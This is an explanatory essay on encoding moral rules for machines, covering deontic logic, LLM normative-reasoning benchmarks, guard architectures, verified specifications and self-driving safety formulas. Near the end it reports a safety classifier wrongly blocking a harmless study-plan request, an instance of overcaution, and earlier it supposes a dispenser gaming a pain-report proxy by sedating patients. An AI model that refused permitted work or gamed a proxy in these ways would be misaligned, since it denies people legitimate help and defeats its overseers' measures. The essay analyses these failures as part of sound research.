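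Kantians and critics of Kant should agree that this is a failure of formalisation. But someone also has to make moral judgements when describing an action. Singh considers a maxim of lying for easy money that applies only to people called John Doe. It passes the test because so few people have that name. To exclude it, somebody must judge that names are morally irrelevant. Singh leaves the task of turning real situations into maxims to future work. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) has since presented another logic for the same formula.

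### What a computer can prove about a code

The theorem "If O* is in force and the robots meet their obligations, the best outcome happens" is true whether or not anyone ought to adopt O*. It needs no evaluative premise because the code appears in the "if" clause. The same is true of the proofs that the data protection rules contradict each other in standard deontic logic and that an agent follows a given policy. The director and the doctor could both accept all of these results, including those about each other's codes.

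Such results can still change what people value. Someone who learns that their rules would leave a family in a burning house has a reason to revise the rules, although they could logically accept the conclusion instead. Their reason is that they already think the house ought to evacuate the family, which is another evaluative premise. Dennis and Fisher therefore recommend testing a system on scenarios where people have already identified the right action, as well as proving that it applies its theory correctly.

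Recent systems keep the same division of labour. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) describes a system that gives the verdicts of several moral theories on a lie, so that a user can compare them. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes how Priya and Rao used a deontic logic with time to analyse systems that assess loans and COMPAS, a score used to predict reoffending. It also proposes applying ethical checks throughout an AI system's development, with whoever configures the system deciding which principles take priority when they conflict.

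## Why did these encodings not become the way AI systems are governed?

The hospital robots that Bringsjord and colleagues designed in 2006 would have had to prove an act permissible before performing it, but today's language models answer without such a proof. The is-ought gap explains only part of this outcome. It explains why nobody could derive the robots' moral axioms from facts, but hospitals already run on rules that nobody has derived that way, and engineers could have given machines the same rules. Most of the other obstacles would have remained even if everyone had agreed about ethics.

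### Duties that arise from breaking other duties

One obstacle was the logic. In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a man, Jones, whose neighbours need help:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

These sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the rest. Let g be "Jones goes" and t be "Jones tells them". The natural translation into standard deontic logic is:

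1. Og
2. O(if g, then t)
3. If not g, then O(not t)
4. Not g

Lines 1 and 2 make both g and "if g, then t" true in every ideal world, so t is true in every ideal world too. But lines 3 and 4 together give O(not t), so t is false in every ideal world. Standard deontic logic requires at least one ideal world, and t would have to be both true and false in it.

Moving an O removes the contradiction, but then one of the duties follows from another line and adds nothing. If line 3 becomes O(if not g, then not t), it follows from line 1, because "not g" is false in every ideal world. If line 2 becomes "if g, then Ot", it follows from line 4, because line 4 makes g false and an "if" sentence with a false first part is true. The data protection rules from which Isabelle derived a duty to kill Mary have the same structure as Chisholm's example.

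The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* sorts the proposed solutions by what they change, such as the "ought" operator, the "if", or the treatment of actions or time. Suppose that Jones is at home and could still go, but has decided not to. Whether he ought to tell his neighbours that he is coming depends on the repair:

| Repair | How it works | Ought Jones to tell them? |
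|---|---|---|
| Conditional obligation (system E) | A duty under a condition does not become unconditional when the condition comes true | Yes, although he ought not to given that he stays |
| A stronger "if" | "If Jones goes, he ought to tell them" is not true merely because he stays | No |
| Two kinds of "ought" (Carmo and Jones) | One concerns what is ideal, the other what is best given what is already settled | Ideally he ought to go and tell them, but not once it is settled that he stays |
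| Time | Duties change as options close | Yes, until it is too late to go |

Moral philosophers disagree about cases like this. Some think people ought to do their part in the best course open to them, so Jones ought to go and say he is coming. Others think our duties depend on what we will actually do, so if Jones won't go, he ought not to say he will. The first group objects that people could then escape a duty just by resolving to ignore it.

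The same choice could affect a patient. Suppose a doctor ought to come to the ward. If the doctor comes, the dispenser ought to hold back the next dose until after the examination, and if not, it ought to release the dose on time. The doctor could come but isn't going to. A dispenser that acted on the unconditional duties in system E would hold back the dose, leaving the patient in pain, waiting for an examination that won't happen. Most people would want it to release the dose, since the failure is the doctor's, not the machine's. Jones's case is harder to judge because the failure is his own.

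The contradiction is an engineering problem because it shows that standard deontic logic is unsuited to rules that people break, but choosing a replacement is partly a moral judgement. The contradiction was probably a minor reason why encodings did not spread, since logics that avoid it have existed for decades.

### Fifty entries and no agreed theory

A hospital also needs axioms to put into the logic, and researchers did not agree on where to get them. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 49 papers that described an ethical machine in enough detail to build it, and classified 50 entries by ethical theory. Fifteen relied on rules or duties, 9 on consequences and 2 on judging each case separately. Another 12 combined theories, 4 left the choice to the user, and 8 had no clear theory.

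The is-ought gap partly explains this variety, because no experiment could show that the 15 were right and the 9 wrong. But people can adopt rules despite disagreeing. Hospitals have codes of conduct even though their staff hold different moral theories. The survey recommends combining ethical theory with the standards that experts in a field already accept, and finds that most of the projects had not done this.

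The survey also recorded how researchers evaluated their systems:

| Evaluation | Entries |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| Informal, such as a few example scenarios | 14 |
| Test against experts, non-experts or laws | 15 |
| Formal proof | 9 |
| Both a test and a proof | 1 |

Tolmeijer and colleagues write that over half of the authors gave no evaluation or only an informal one, though the counts in their table come to exactly half (25 of 50). Either way, a hospital that wanted to buy an ethical machine would have had little evidence on which to base the decision.

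The logic-based projects do better than average on this measure. The automatic prover for the hospital codes and the program for double effect are among the nine entries with a proof. Such a proof does not show whether a code gives acceptable answers on the ward. To test that, somebody has to write down the correct answers, but the survey found no benchmarks for the field and no consensus on what the correct output would be.

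This lack of testing has two causes. First, an answer key for moral questions contains evaluative premises, and people who disagree about those premises will mark the same answer differently. Second, researchers neglected practical steps that the is-ought gap did not prevent. They could have collected the many ordinary cases on which experts agree, as the survey recommends, and they rarely published their code, which made it hard for others to check or extend a system.

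### From sensor readings to "harm"

A machine cannot use a rule such as "never harm a patient" unless it can detect when the rule applies. Most of the surveyed systems relied on a person for this. Only 27% processed their input automatically, and the others needed someone to prepare it, for example by writing out the case in logical formulas.

In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs uses a thought experiment to show how hard it is to automate this step. A robot has a deliberately trivial moral code, which forbids it to knock down any tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. The red tower belongs to someone else. When the operator says "knock down the red tower", the robot refuses. The operator then steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight, and the robot drives into the cans because nobody has told it that driving forward can knock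 down a tower.

The programmer can add a rule about driving into towers, but the red tower might be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower might topple onto it. The operator can also lie by saying that the robot's sensor is broken and the red tower is really green. If the robot believes this, it will knock the tower down. If it trusts its sensors over the operator, the operator can claim that the owner has given the tower away. Briggs imagines a robot that stops believing anyone who has given it a forbidden order. It is harder to fool, but it is useless to honest people who forgot which tower was whose.

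Everyone in this story could accept the rule about towers, so the robot's failures are engineering failures. The designers make a value judgement only when they decide how suspicious the robot should be, because they must weigh the harm from deception against the harm from ignoring honest people. "Harms" is a harder predicate than "knocks down", because a reading of nine breaths a minute counts as harm only relative to a default that somebody has chosen.

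Looking further ahead also takes more computation. A dispenser that chooses among ten doses every hour has 10²⁴ possible sequences of doses in a day, not counting anything the patient or nurses might do. Simulating every action was feasible for the robot in a grid of 25 squares, but a ward is far larger. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that designers may have to approximate the consequences, and must then check the approximation still gives the right answer. Briggs adds that if moral reasoning slows a machine down too much, the people who buy it may leave the reasoning out.

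### Training instead of axioms

Language models made recognising situations much easier. A model can read "she hasn't slept and keeps holding her side" and infer that the patient is in pain, although no programmer has defined pain for it. Developers can also guide it with instructions in ordinary language, including the long written specifications that some AI companies now use. This is probably the main reason training displaced encoding. Logic-based systems could draw reliable conclusions from a description of the ward, but they could not produce that description themselves, as trained systems could.

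Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, argue that a fixed set of rules has to capture a setting's moral complexity in advance. That is hard for a system used only in a hospital, and much harder for a model that people use for almost anything.

Trained models still need evaluative premises, which now come from the people who judge their answers or write their principles. Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million moral judgements from members of the public, predicted such judgements accurately but had systematic biases. Jahn and colleagues take these biases as evidence that data alone is not enough for robust moral reasoning.

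The change also had a drawback. Anyone can read and dispute the axioms of an encoded system, but a trained network mixes its goals with its constraints, which Jahn and colleagues call the flattening problem. When such a network does something wrong, an auditor may be unable to tell whether it had a bad rule, misapplied a good one or misread the situation.

### Can language models reason about duties?

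Some researchers think that deontic logic has found a new role rather than failed, partly in testing language models. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) presents 640 short problems about obligation and permission, based on 11 patterns of inference. The model reads a premise and a conclusion and must decide whether the conclusion follows. Some of the sentences agree with common sense ("it is not obligatory to eat breakfast"), some contradict it ("it is not obligatory to care for your children") and some contain nonsense words. Another 480 problems have two premises, such as a rule for first-year students and a fact about Mia. The paper also includes matching problems about what is certain or possible, for comparison.

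They tested five models from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. The best was GPT-4o:

| GPT-4o's accuracy | No examples | One example per pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation and permission, one premise | 84% | 97% |
| Certainty and possibility, one premise | 94% | 92% |
| Obligation, two premises | 78% | 92% |
| Certainty, two premises | 63% | 84% |

Without examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on the one-premise problems about duties was 94% when the content agreed with common sense and 72% when it did not. People make similar mistakes. GPT-4o also accepted the step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory" every time, but accepted the step from "obligatory" to "permitted" 57% of the time, although the two steps are logically equivalent.

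That inconsistency comes partly from the wording. One problem asks whether "you must take care of your health" implies "you can choose to take care of your health". GPT-4o answered that it does not, since a duty is not optional. In deontic logic, "permitted" covers everything not forbidden, including duties, but most English speakers would probably agree with GPT-4o.

Part of the answer key is also disputed. In standard deontic logic, "you must post the letter" implies "you must post the letter or burn it", because the letter is posted or burned in any world where it is posted. Many people find this absurd, and Ozeki and colleagues mark the inference as invalid. GPT-4o agreed with their key on 40% of these problems without examples, and on all of them when given one example of each pattern. But the example about obligations with "or" showed the expected answer, so GPT-4o may have learned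 only which convention the test used.

Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, tested whether models treat the word "must" as proof of a duty. They added phrases such as "must" or "ought to" to 445 everyday scenarios that contain no obligation, then asked models whether each sentence was deontic. Six models classified at most 4% of the scenarios as deontic without the added phrases, and between 54% and 98% with them, depending on the model. "Must not" had much the same effect.

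People are also sensitive to these words, but less so. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (a clear obligation), adding the words raised the average human rating of everyday scenarios from 1.9 to 3.3, and GPT-4o's from 0.1 to 4.9. The models improved when the prompt included two positive and two negative examples and asked for reasoning, with the average share of everyday scenarios they marked as obligations falling from 88% to 28%.

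The main question in this experiment is ambiguous, because a linguist might reasonably call any sentence with "must" deontic. When Park and colleagues asked instead whether the sentence required compliance in all cases, GPT-4o and two other models almost never answered yes for the everyday scenarios, with or without "must", but other models still did. In a separate set of 110 stories about people who could not fulfil an obligation, the added words did not consistently change the models' answers about whether the obligation still held.

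The finding still matters for a dispenser that takes instructions from a language model. "The patient must have 60 milligrams" might be a doctor's order, a relative's plea or a line in a leaflet, and the word "must" doesn't show which. The fact that someone said "must" is a descriptive premise, so a model that infers a duty from it has added a bridge principle.

### Checking a model's argument

A theorem prover can sometimes expose such additions. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, a language model translates a moral argument into formulas, and Isabelle checks whether the conclusion follows. If the proof fails, the model is shown where and revises the argument, up to three times. The researchers tried this on 103 cases with two models and four logics. About half of the cases use patterns typical of medical ethics, such as weighing one principle against another.

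GPT-4o with standard deontic logic did best, reaching a valid argument in 80 of the 103 cases. Ordinary first-order logic did worst overall, although it was the best for common-sense reasoning. It has no built-in "ought", so someone has to add even "what is obligatory is permitted" as an axiom. The two logics of conditional obligation, system E and Carmo and Jones's, led to more badly formed formulas. Although standard deontic logic did best, that does not make it safe for a ward, because it still fails on rules like Chisholm's.

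In one case, a patient severely confused by fever refuses a simple treatment that would save their life. The premises are that you should respect others' autonomy and that promoting their wellbeing is good, and the conclusion is that you ought to treat the patient. The first proof failed. With standard deontic logic, the model then added, roughly, that you ought to give the treatment when its benefit is the main consideration and the reason against it no longer applies. With Carmo and Jones's logic, it added that the duty to promote wellbeing takes precedence when a refusal is not autonomous.

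Both additions are evaluative premises. The prover found the gap in the argument, and the language model filled it with whatever would make the proof work. The success rate therefore measures how often the model could complete an argument, not how often the completed argument had acceptable premises. Most people would accept the premises about the feverish patient, but a model could repair a bad argument in the same way. The method is most useful if a person then reads what the model added.

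### A logic that supervises a trained system

GRACE, the architecture that Jahn and colleagues propose, gives logic a more active role. It surrounds a trained AI agent with other components:

- A moral module works out, in an explicit logic of reasons, which types of action are permissible.
- The trained agent chooses the most useful action of a permissible type.
- A guard checks the chosen action and can block it.
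- A moral advisor outside the system, such as a person or an expert committee, corrects the moral module case by case and gives reasons.

The example is an AI therapist that starts with two rules, to protect sensitive data and to follow the patient's wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is sensitive, so the system protects it and does nothing. The advisor objects that it should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm, and the moral module adds a rule to report such risks, which takes priority over protecting data. When the therapist later tries to report the risk by phone, the guard can block the call if the number isn't an emergency number.

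This design addresses several of the older problems. The rules do not have to be complete in advance, and the trained agent can help with situations that nobody has formalised. An auditor can read the rules separately from the agent's goals. But the system still has to recognise a foreseeable risk of harm in a patient's message, and the guard may only be able to estimate the probability that an action is of a permissible type. Small prototypes exist for reinforcement learning and language models. Jahn and colleagues are building the full system and have not yet measured how reliable it is or how much it reduces performance.

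GRACE does not close the is-ought gap, because the moral advisor supplies the evaluative premises and has final authority over them. The advisor may also leave some conflicts between rules unresolved. Suppose the patient adds, "please do not intervene". The system then has a rule to report the risk and a rule to follow the patient's wishes, with no priority between them. The moral module therefore permits either action and the trained agent chooses, perhaps based on how likely the harm is or how each option would affect its own objective. An auditor could see that the rules allowed both actions, but the reason for the choice would be inside the trained agent, which is the hardest part of the system to interpret.

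## Can the value judgements be confined to a short specification that people can review?

In GRACE, a moral advisor supplies evaluative premises one case at a time. People could instead write all of these premises in advance, in one short specification. Everyone affected could debate it, and machines could then write the program, prove that it meets the specification and check the proof.

For the dispenser, the document might fit on half a page:

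1. The total released in any 24 hours never exceeds M.
2. M is 40 milligrams, or 60 if a doctor has recorded that the patient is dying.
3. Within that limit, the machine releases whatever the patient asks for.

The director and the doctor can argue about line 2 without reading any code. When the hospital approves the document, it adopts the bridge principle that a dispenser acts as it ought to if it meets these requirements. The is-ought gap remains, but anyone can now read the premise the hospital uses to cross it.

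Miranda applies the proposal to AI-written proofs: "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." Language models write faster than anyone can read, so a person who tries to check every line soon starts to skim. If the argument is in Lean, the kernel can check the proof, and the person only has to understand the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, has a short statement, though few people can follow its proof.

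Checking the question means confirming that the formalisation is faithful and deciding whether its author asked for the right thing. Asking for the wrong thing does little harm with Fermat's Last Theorem, because an uninteresting theorem hurts nobody. With the dispenser, the director and the doctor disagree about what the right thing to ask for is. Miranda suspects that people may never be able to let machines decide what to ask.

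### How short is the specification of a real system?

The proposal has a precedent in seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the software that controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with one another. In 2009 its developers finished a proof, in the proof assistant Isabelle, that the kernel's C code does what its specification describes and nothing more.

| Part of seL4 in 2009 | Lines |
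|---|---|
| Specification | 4,900 |
| C code | 8,700, of which the proof covers 7,500 |
| Proof | 200,000 |

According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, a page from the group that did the work, the proof would make a stack of paper about half a metre high if printed. Reviewers who trust Isabelle can skip the proof and read only the specification, which is about one-fortieth as long. But the specification is still more than half as long as the C code, or about a third as long if both are in Isabelle's notation. The developers also changed the specification some 300 times during the first stage of the proof, partly because the work exposed mistakes in the design, so reviewers who had approved the first draft would have had to review it again.

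Reviewers can read less if they care about only a few consequences. The seL4 developers have also proved, for some versions of the kernel, that no program can change data or learn another program's information without authorisation. That requirement is short enough for a committee to debate. The separation between values and proofs works well here because the value judgement lies in the word "authorisation", which the developers leave to whoever sets up the system. A hospital, for example, could decide whether its billing software may change M and record its decision in a separate configuration file. The kernel would then enforce that decision, whether or not it was a good one.

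seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* also lists the assumptions behind the proofs. Reviewers must trust the hardware, about 340 lines of assembly code, the 1,200 lines that start the kernel, and any device that can write directly to memory. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing, so one program might still infer another's secret from how long an operation takes. The developers advise people who are worried about the proof to worry about the assumptions instead. In more than 15 years they have found no functional defects in the verified code, but small defects in every class of unverified code. They still test the verified code, because the specification might not match what they intended.

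A committee that reviews only the specification would therefore miss the most likely causes of failure. It also needs to review the list of assumptions, which makes the document longer.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a similar approach for AI systems. Their framework adds a verifier to the world model and the specification. The verifier guarantees that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, either by proving it or by putting an upper limit on the probability of failure. They argue that tests alone can't provide such a guarantee. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later helped engineers reduce the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

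Value judgements enter through the specification. The definition requires it to encode "societal risk criteria, which should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". For the dispenser, one criterion might be a limit of one serious overdose per 100,000 patient-days. Because of the word "ideally", a company could apparently choose the criteria alone and still meet the definition. Even if the public chose them, we would need the premise that the system ought to follow the public's choice, as we would with any other fair procedure.

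Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of writing a specification on eight levels, by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. The dispenser examples in this table illustrate what each level might involve.

| Level | Kind of specification | Example for the dispenser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The machine has no stated limit |
| 1 | Human judges rate the system by intuition | Nurses rate a sample of its doses |
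| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | "Relieve pain without endangering the patient" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | At most M in any 24 hours |
| 4 | Formal logic that uses neural networks to recognise some concepts | No dose for an oversedated patient, where a network decides who is oversedated |
| 5 | Parts written by AI, all audited by people | Hundreds of rules about drug interactions, which pharmacists check |
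| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A formal definition of harm to a patient |
| 7 | Everything that people might want, in all contexts | The same, plus everything else |

The levels meant to provide more safety are mostly harder to review. A committee can read a level 3 rule in a minute. At level 4, it can read the word "oversedated", but the network's weights determine which patients count as oversedated. At level 6, a definition of harm needs a default, which readers may overlook. A level 7 specification would not be short, and its writers would have to settle every moral dispute that might affect the system.

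One could keep the document short by replacing a hard concept with a proxy, something easier to measure that usually correlates with it. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy may stop tracking the concept once a capable system optimises for the proxy, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, if the hospital measured pain relief by how rarely patients reported pain, a machine could score well by sedating patients until they could not speak.

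Dalrymple and colleagues present their example specifications as outlines, and much work remains to complete them. The specification for translating a program into another programming language is fairly clear, because the new program should do the same as the old one. The specification for a medical diagnosis system includes "precise and effective treatment recommendations". The director and the doctor would both approve this phrase and then disagree about whether 40 milligrams is effective. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications are hard to write for systems with open-ended tasks.

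They also suggest that AI could help by finding cases where two candidate specifications differ. The director's and the doctor's drafts might agree about nearly every patient but differ on the dying patient who asks for 60 milligrams. A program that found this case would show the committee what it had to decide.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop this approach. The programme began in 2024 under Dalrymple. It aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers" that verify its safety.

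The programme has since narrowed its aims. Its new director, Ammann, explains in *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training specialised models to building tools for formal modelling and proof, and its applications now start with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also cancelled a second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

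ARIA chose cybersecurity because the need was urgent, but the choice also makes the value judgements easier to agree on. Hardly anyone thinks strangers should be able to read a hospital's passwords, whereas people may disagree about who should lose power first when software manages an electricity grid during a shortage.

Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is therefore funding tools that help people find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. ARIA also funds six teams, with backgrounds including law, economics and philosophy, to study how specifications can reflect the values of society. One aim is to find ways for people with different interests to deliberate about acceptable risk. Ammann hopes the results will be close to what the affected public would endorse on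 reflection. That standard resembles extrapolated volition and needs a similar bridge principle.

A reviewer could easily miss the value judgement in one of Ammann's examples, a specification that limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. A dispenser that never released any drug would satisfy it. A committee might approve the specification as a technical detail, although it settles the dispute about the default for a dying patient.

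### A safe following distance

Self-driving cars have a more developed specification called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua introduced at the company Mobileye in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted a mathematical model because road tests would take too long. Human drivers cause about one death per million hours of driving, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assumed that society would accept machines only if they were a thousand times safer. Showing this on the road would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and a company would have to start again whenever it changed the software.

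RSS interprets the duty of care, a legal principle that people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It formalises five rules. Cars should not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on their right of way. They should take care where visibility is poor and avoid any accident if they can do so without causing another.

The rule about hitting someone from behind becomes a minimum distance. Suppose that the car in front suddenly brakes. The car behind takes some time to respond, during which it may even be accelerating, and then brakes until it stops. Let:

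- v and w be the speeds of the rear and front cars;
- t be the rear car's response time;
- a be the most that the rear car accelerates during that time;
- b be the least that it brakes afterwards;
- B be the most that the front car brakes.

The rear car travels vt + ½at² while responding and (v + at)²/2b while braking. The front car travels w²/2B before it stops. The gap has to cover the difference, so the minimum safe distance is

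d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/2b − w²/2B,

or zero if this is negative.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the response time is 1 second, a is 3 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². If b is 4 m/s², the distance is 30 + 1.5 + 136.1 − 56.2, or about 111 metres. If b is 6 m/s², the third term falls to 90.75 and the distance is 66 metres.

If the gap falls below d, the rear car has to respond as described until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, provided the front car brakes no harder than B and does not reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises RSS for motion along the road in the theorem prover KeYmaera X and proves that no collisions occur.

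### Facts and judgements in the formula

The distances of 111 and 66 metres both come from the requirement never to hit the car in front, and the proof is equally valid for both. They differ because of a number in the formula, and most of the formula's numbers combine something measurable with a judgement about reasonable risk.

| Number | What we can measure | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
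| Speeds | The speeds of both cars | Nothing |
| Response time, t | How quickly this car responds | For human drivers, how slow a driver to allow for |
| Own acceleration, a | What the engine can do | How far to restrict it |
| Own braking, b | What the brakes, tyres and road allow | How hard the car should be prepared to brake |
| Front car's braking, B | How often cars brake harder than this | How rare an event must be before we ignore it |

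With a larger b, cars can drive closer together, but passengers have to put up with harder braking in an emergency. If cars are 5 metres long and all keep the minimum distance, a lane carries about 930 cars an hour when b is 4 and about 1,520 when b is 6. Engineers can calculate these figures, but not how much discomfort or risk a shorter journey is worth.

The choice of B matters most when it turns out to be wrong. Suppose b is 6, the gap is 66 metres and the front driver brakes at 10 m/s² because a child has run into the road. In the formula's worst case, the rear car is still moving at about 42 km/h when it hits the front car. RSS holds a car responsible for an accident if it did not respond properly, but the rear car did everything RSS requires. The choice of B therefore affects both how far apart the cars drive and who is to blame.

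Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a larger B covers more of what real drivers do but makes the car more defensive. If B were infinite, the car would have to treat every car in front as if it were standing still, and the distance would rise from 111 to 168 metres. They argue that regulators should set reasonable values. They also write that the meaning of "careful" depends on social norms, which change over time. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which puts RSS into a deontic logic, likewise describes the line between assertive and aggressive driving as dependent on what a particular society accepts.

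This complicates the plan to confine value judgements to the specification, because B is part of the world model. A committee that reviewed only the sentence "never hit the car in front" would approve it without discussing how much risk to accept.

### Who sets the numbers?

IEEE 2846, a standard from a professional association of engineers, covers the assumptions that self-driving cars should make about other road users. Carmakers, suppliers, universities and governments helped write it. IEEE's overview (2022) describes it as the only standard that provides a framework for acceptable risk. The standard requires a car following another to assume a maximum for the front car's braking, but the overview gives this maximum as a symbol, with no number. The standard defines "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as technically possible and having "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The definition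 doesn't specify how high the rate must be, so read literally it would include any possible behaviour with a measurable rate, however low.

IEEE found only two such numbers in existing regulations. A German rule allows a car to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². With this value for B, the distances in the example rise from 111 to 123 metres and from 66 to 77. A United Nations regulation on automatic lane-keeping treats any braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. A car following at 66 metres would therefore need an emergency manoeuvre whenever the car in front braked as hard as the model allows. In 2024 IEEE published a recommended practice on finding suitable values, and in 2025 it extended the standard to more situations, including lane changes.

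*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) offers a way to separate the facts from the judgement. Researchers estimate how often each type of situation occurs per hour of driving. They then look for a range of values such that cars meet situations outside it at a chosen rate, ε. Suppose a car in front brakes harder than 8 m/s² once in 10,000 hours, and harder than 10 m/s² once in a million. B is then 8 m/s² if a regulator sets ε at one in 10,000 hours, and 10 m/s² if it sets ε at one in a million.

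Traffic data can determine everything here except ε, which a committee can understand and debate. The committee would also need to know how many of these events lead to crashes and how much a lower ε would slow traffic. But the judgement about rare braking would then be back in the specification, so the value judgement in B is no reason to abandon the proposal.

Other judgements are built into the structure of the rules. If two cars meet head-on in one lane, RSS assigns them different braking rates, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think the car going the wrong way should brake harder. Most people would agree, but they would not find this judgement in a list of numbers, so someone has to explain the formula to them.

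### Rulebooks for conflicting rules

A self-driving car can't always follow all of its rules. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe rulebooks, a format they used on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule measures how badly a possible outcome violates it. The rules can reflect law, ethics or local culture, and their order of priority determines an ordering of the outcomes.

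Suppose a rulebook forbids a car to hit people, cross a solid line or block traffic, and the rule about people has priority over the other two. A parked van blocks the lane. The car can wait behind it and block traffic, or cross the line to get past. If crossing would mean hitting a cyclist, the car must wait. If the road is clear, what the car must do depends on which of the other two rules has priority, if either does.

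Unlike the ethical policies for uncrewed aircraft, a rulebook can leave those two rules unranked, because it requires only a pre-order, in which some pairs can be unordered. This addresses the objection that some values have no common measure. But the car still has to act, and if the rulebook does not rank the two outcomes, another part of the software will choose between them. Reviewers should therefore look for missing rankings as well as rankings they reject.

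Censi and colleagues also study which changes to a rulebook preserve its existing constraints. This could make review easier. If a city can add a rule about its trams without weakening any national rule, it does not have to reopen the debate about the national rules.

Dalrymple and colleagues use a rulebook as the specification in their example of a guaranteed safe car. They add a smaller core specification, which a backup system maintains when the car is in a situation that its world model doesn't cover.

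### Checking what the document implies

People can approve every line of a specification and still miss what the lines imply together. This happened to the designers of the smart home that would not evacuate its occupants. Dennis and Fisher use that case to argue that a system is not correct just because the people affected have approved its values. Whatever ethical theory a system uses, they would check both that it applies the theory correctly and that it takes the right action in chosen scenarios. Deciding which action is right in a scenario requires a value judgement, but only about that particular case. The director and the doctor might agree on hundreds of cases without agreeing on a theory that explains them.

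One of Dennis and Fisher's scenarios is an emergency landing by an uncrewed aircraft. Its policy ranks harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. The aircraft may have up to four places to land: an empty field, an empty road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. A model checker went through the combinations of available places and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field is available.

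The scenario also reveals a gap in the policy. Landing on the road and landing near the power lines each violate only the rule against damaging property, so the policy gives no reason to prefer either, even though the field with power lines may also have other aircraft on the ground. Someone who read the four principles would probably miss this, but it is easy to see when the options are side by side.

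Scenarios expose similar problems in the half-page document for the dispenser. Under line 3, the machine releases whatever the patient asks for within the limit, so it would give another dose to a patient whose breathing was already dangerously slow. If a doctor recorded that a patient was dying but the patient recovered, the limit would stay at 60 milligrams. The director and the doctor would probably both want to correct these mistakes, which would make the document longer.

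The dying patient who asks for 60 milligrams is a different sort of test case. If the director expects the machine to stop at 40 and others don't, they have no agreed answer to test it against. The scenario can still show them where they disagree before the machine is used on the ward, but they have to settle the disagreement themselves.

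## Does the separation hold for general-purpose systems?

The dispenser does one job, so its designers could state what they wanted from it on half a page. A general-purpose AI system may review a contract, write a program and advise a patient within the same hour. A list of specific limits for everything it might do would be too long to review. A short list has to use broad words such as "harm", which leaves most of the value judgement to whoever interprets them.

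### Judgements outside the specification

Part of that interpretation happens in the world model. Suppose a hospital requires that a dispenser seriously harm at most 5% of patients. In the first week, 2% of patients have a serious overdose, and over the following year another 4% become addicted. An engineer whose world model ends after a week can prove that the machine meets the requirement. If the model also covers the following year, the total is 6% and the machine fails. Both calculations can use accurate data. The choice between them depends on how long the hospital is responsible for what its machine did, which the requirement doesn't specify.

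The choice of variables can leave people out. If the drug is scarce, a machine that gives one patient generous doses may use up what patients on another ward need. A model of a single patient has no variable for those other patients, so no proof in that model can account for their pain.

A trained classifier that decides what counts as harm also contains value judgements. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, describe a user who asked for a study plan in synthetic biology. The request posed no weapons risk, but a safety classifier on the model Claude 4 Opus blocked it. Mistakes of this kind depend partly on where developers set the threshold. Let p be the probability that a request is dangerous, H the cost of allowing a dangerous request and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking has the lower expected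 cost when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, which means when

p > B/(B + H).

If H is 99 times B, the classifier should block any request with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. If H is 9 times B, the threshold is 10%. A request with a 5% chance of being dangerous is therefore blocked under the first weighting and allowed under the second, although the estimated risk is the same. The people who label the training examples make further judgements, which a committee would not see if it read only "do not help with dangerous biology".

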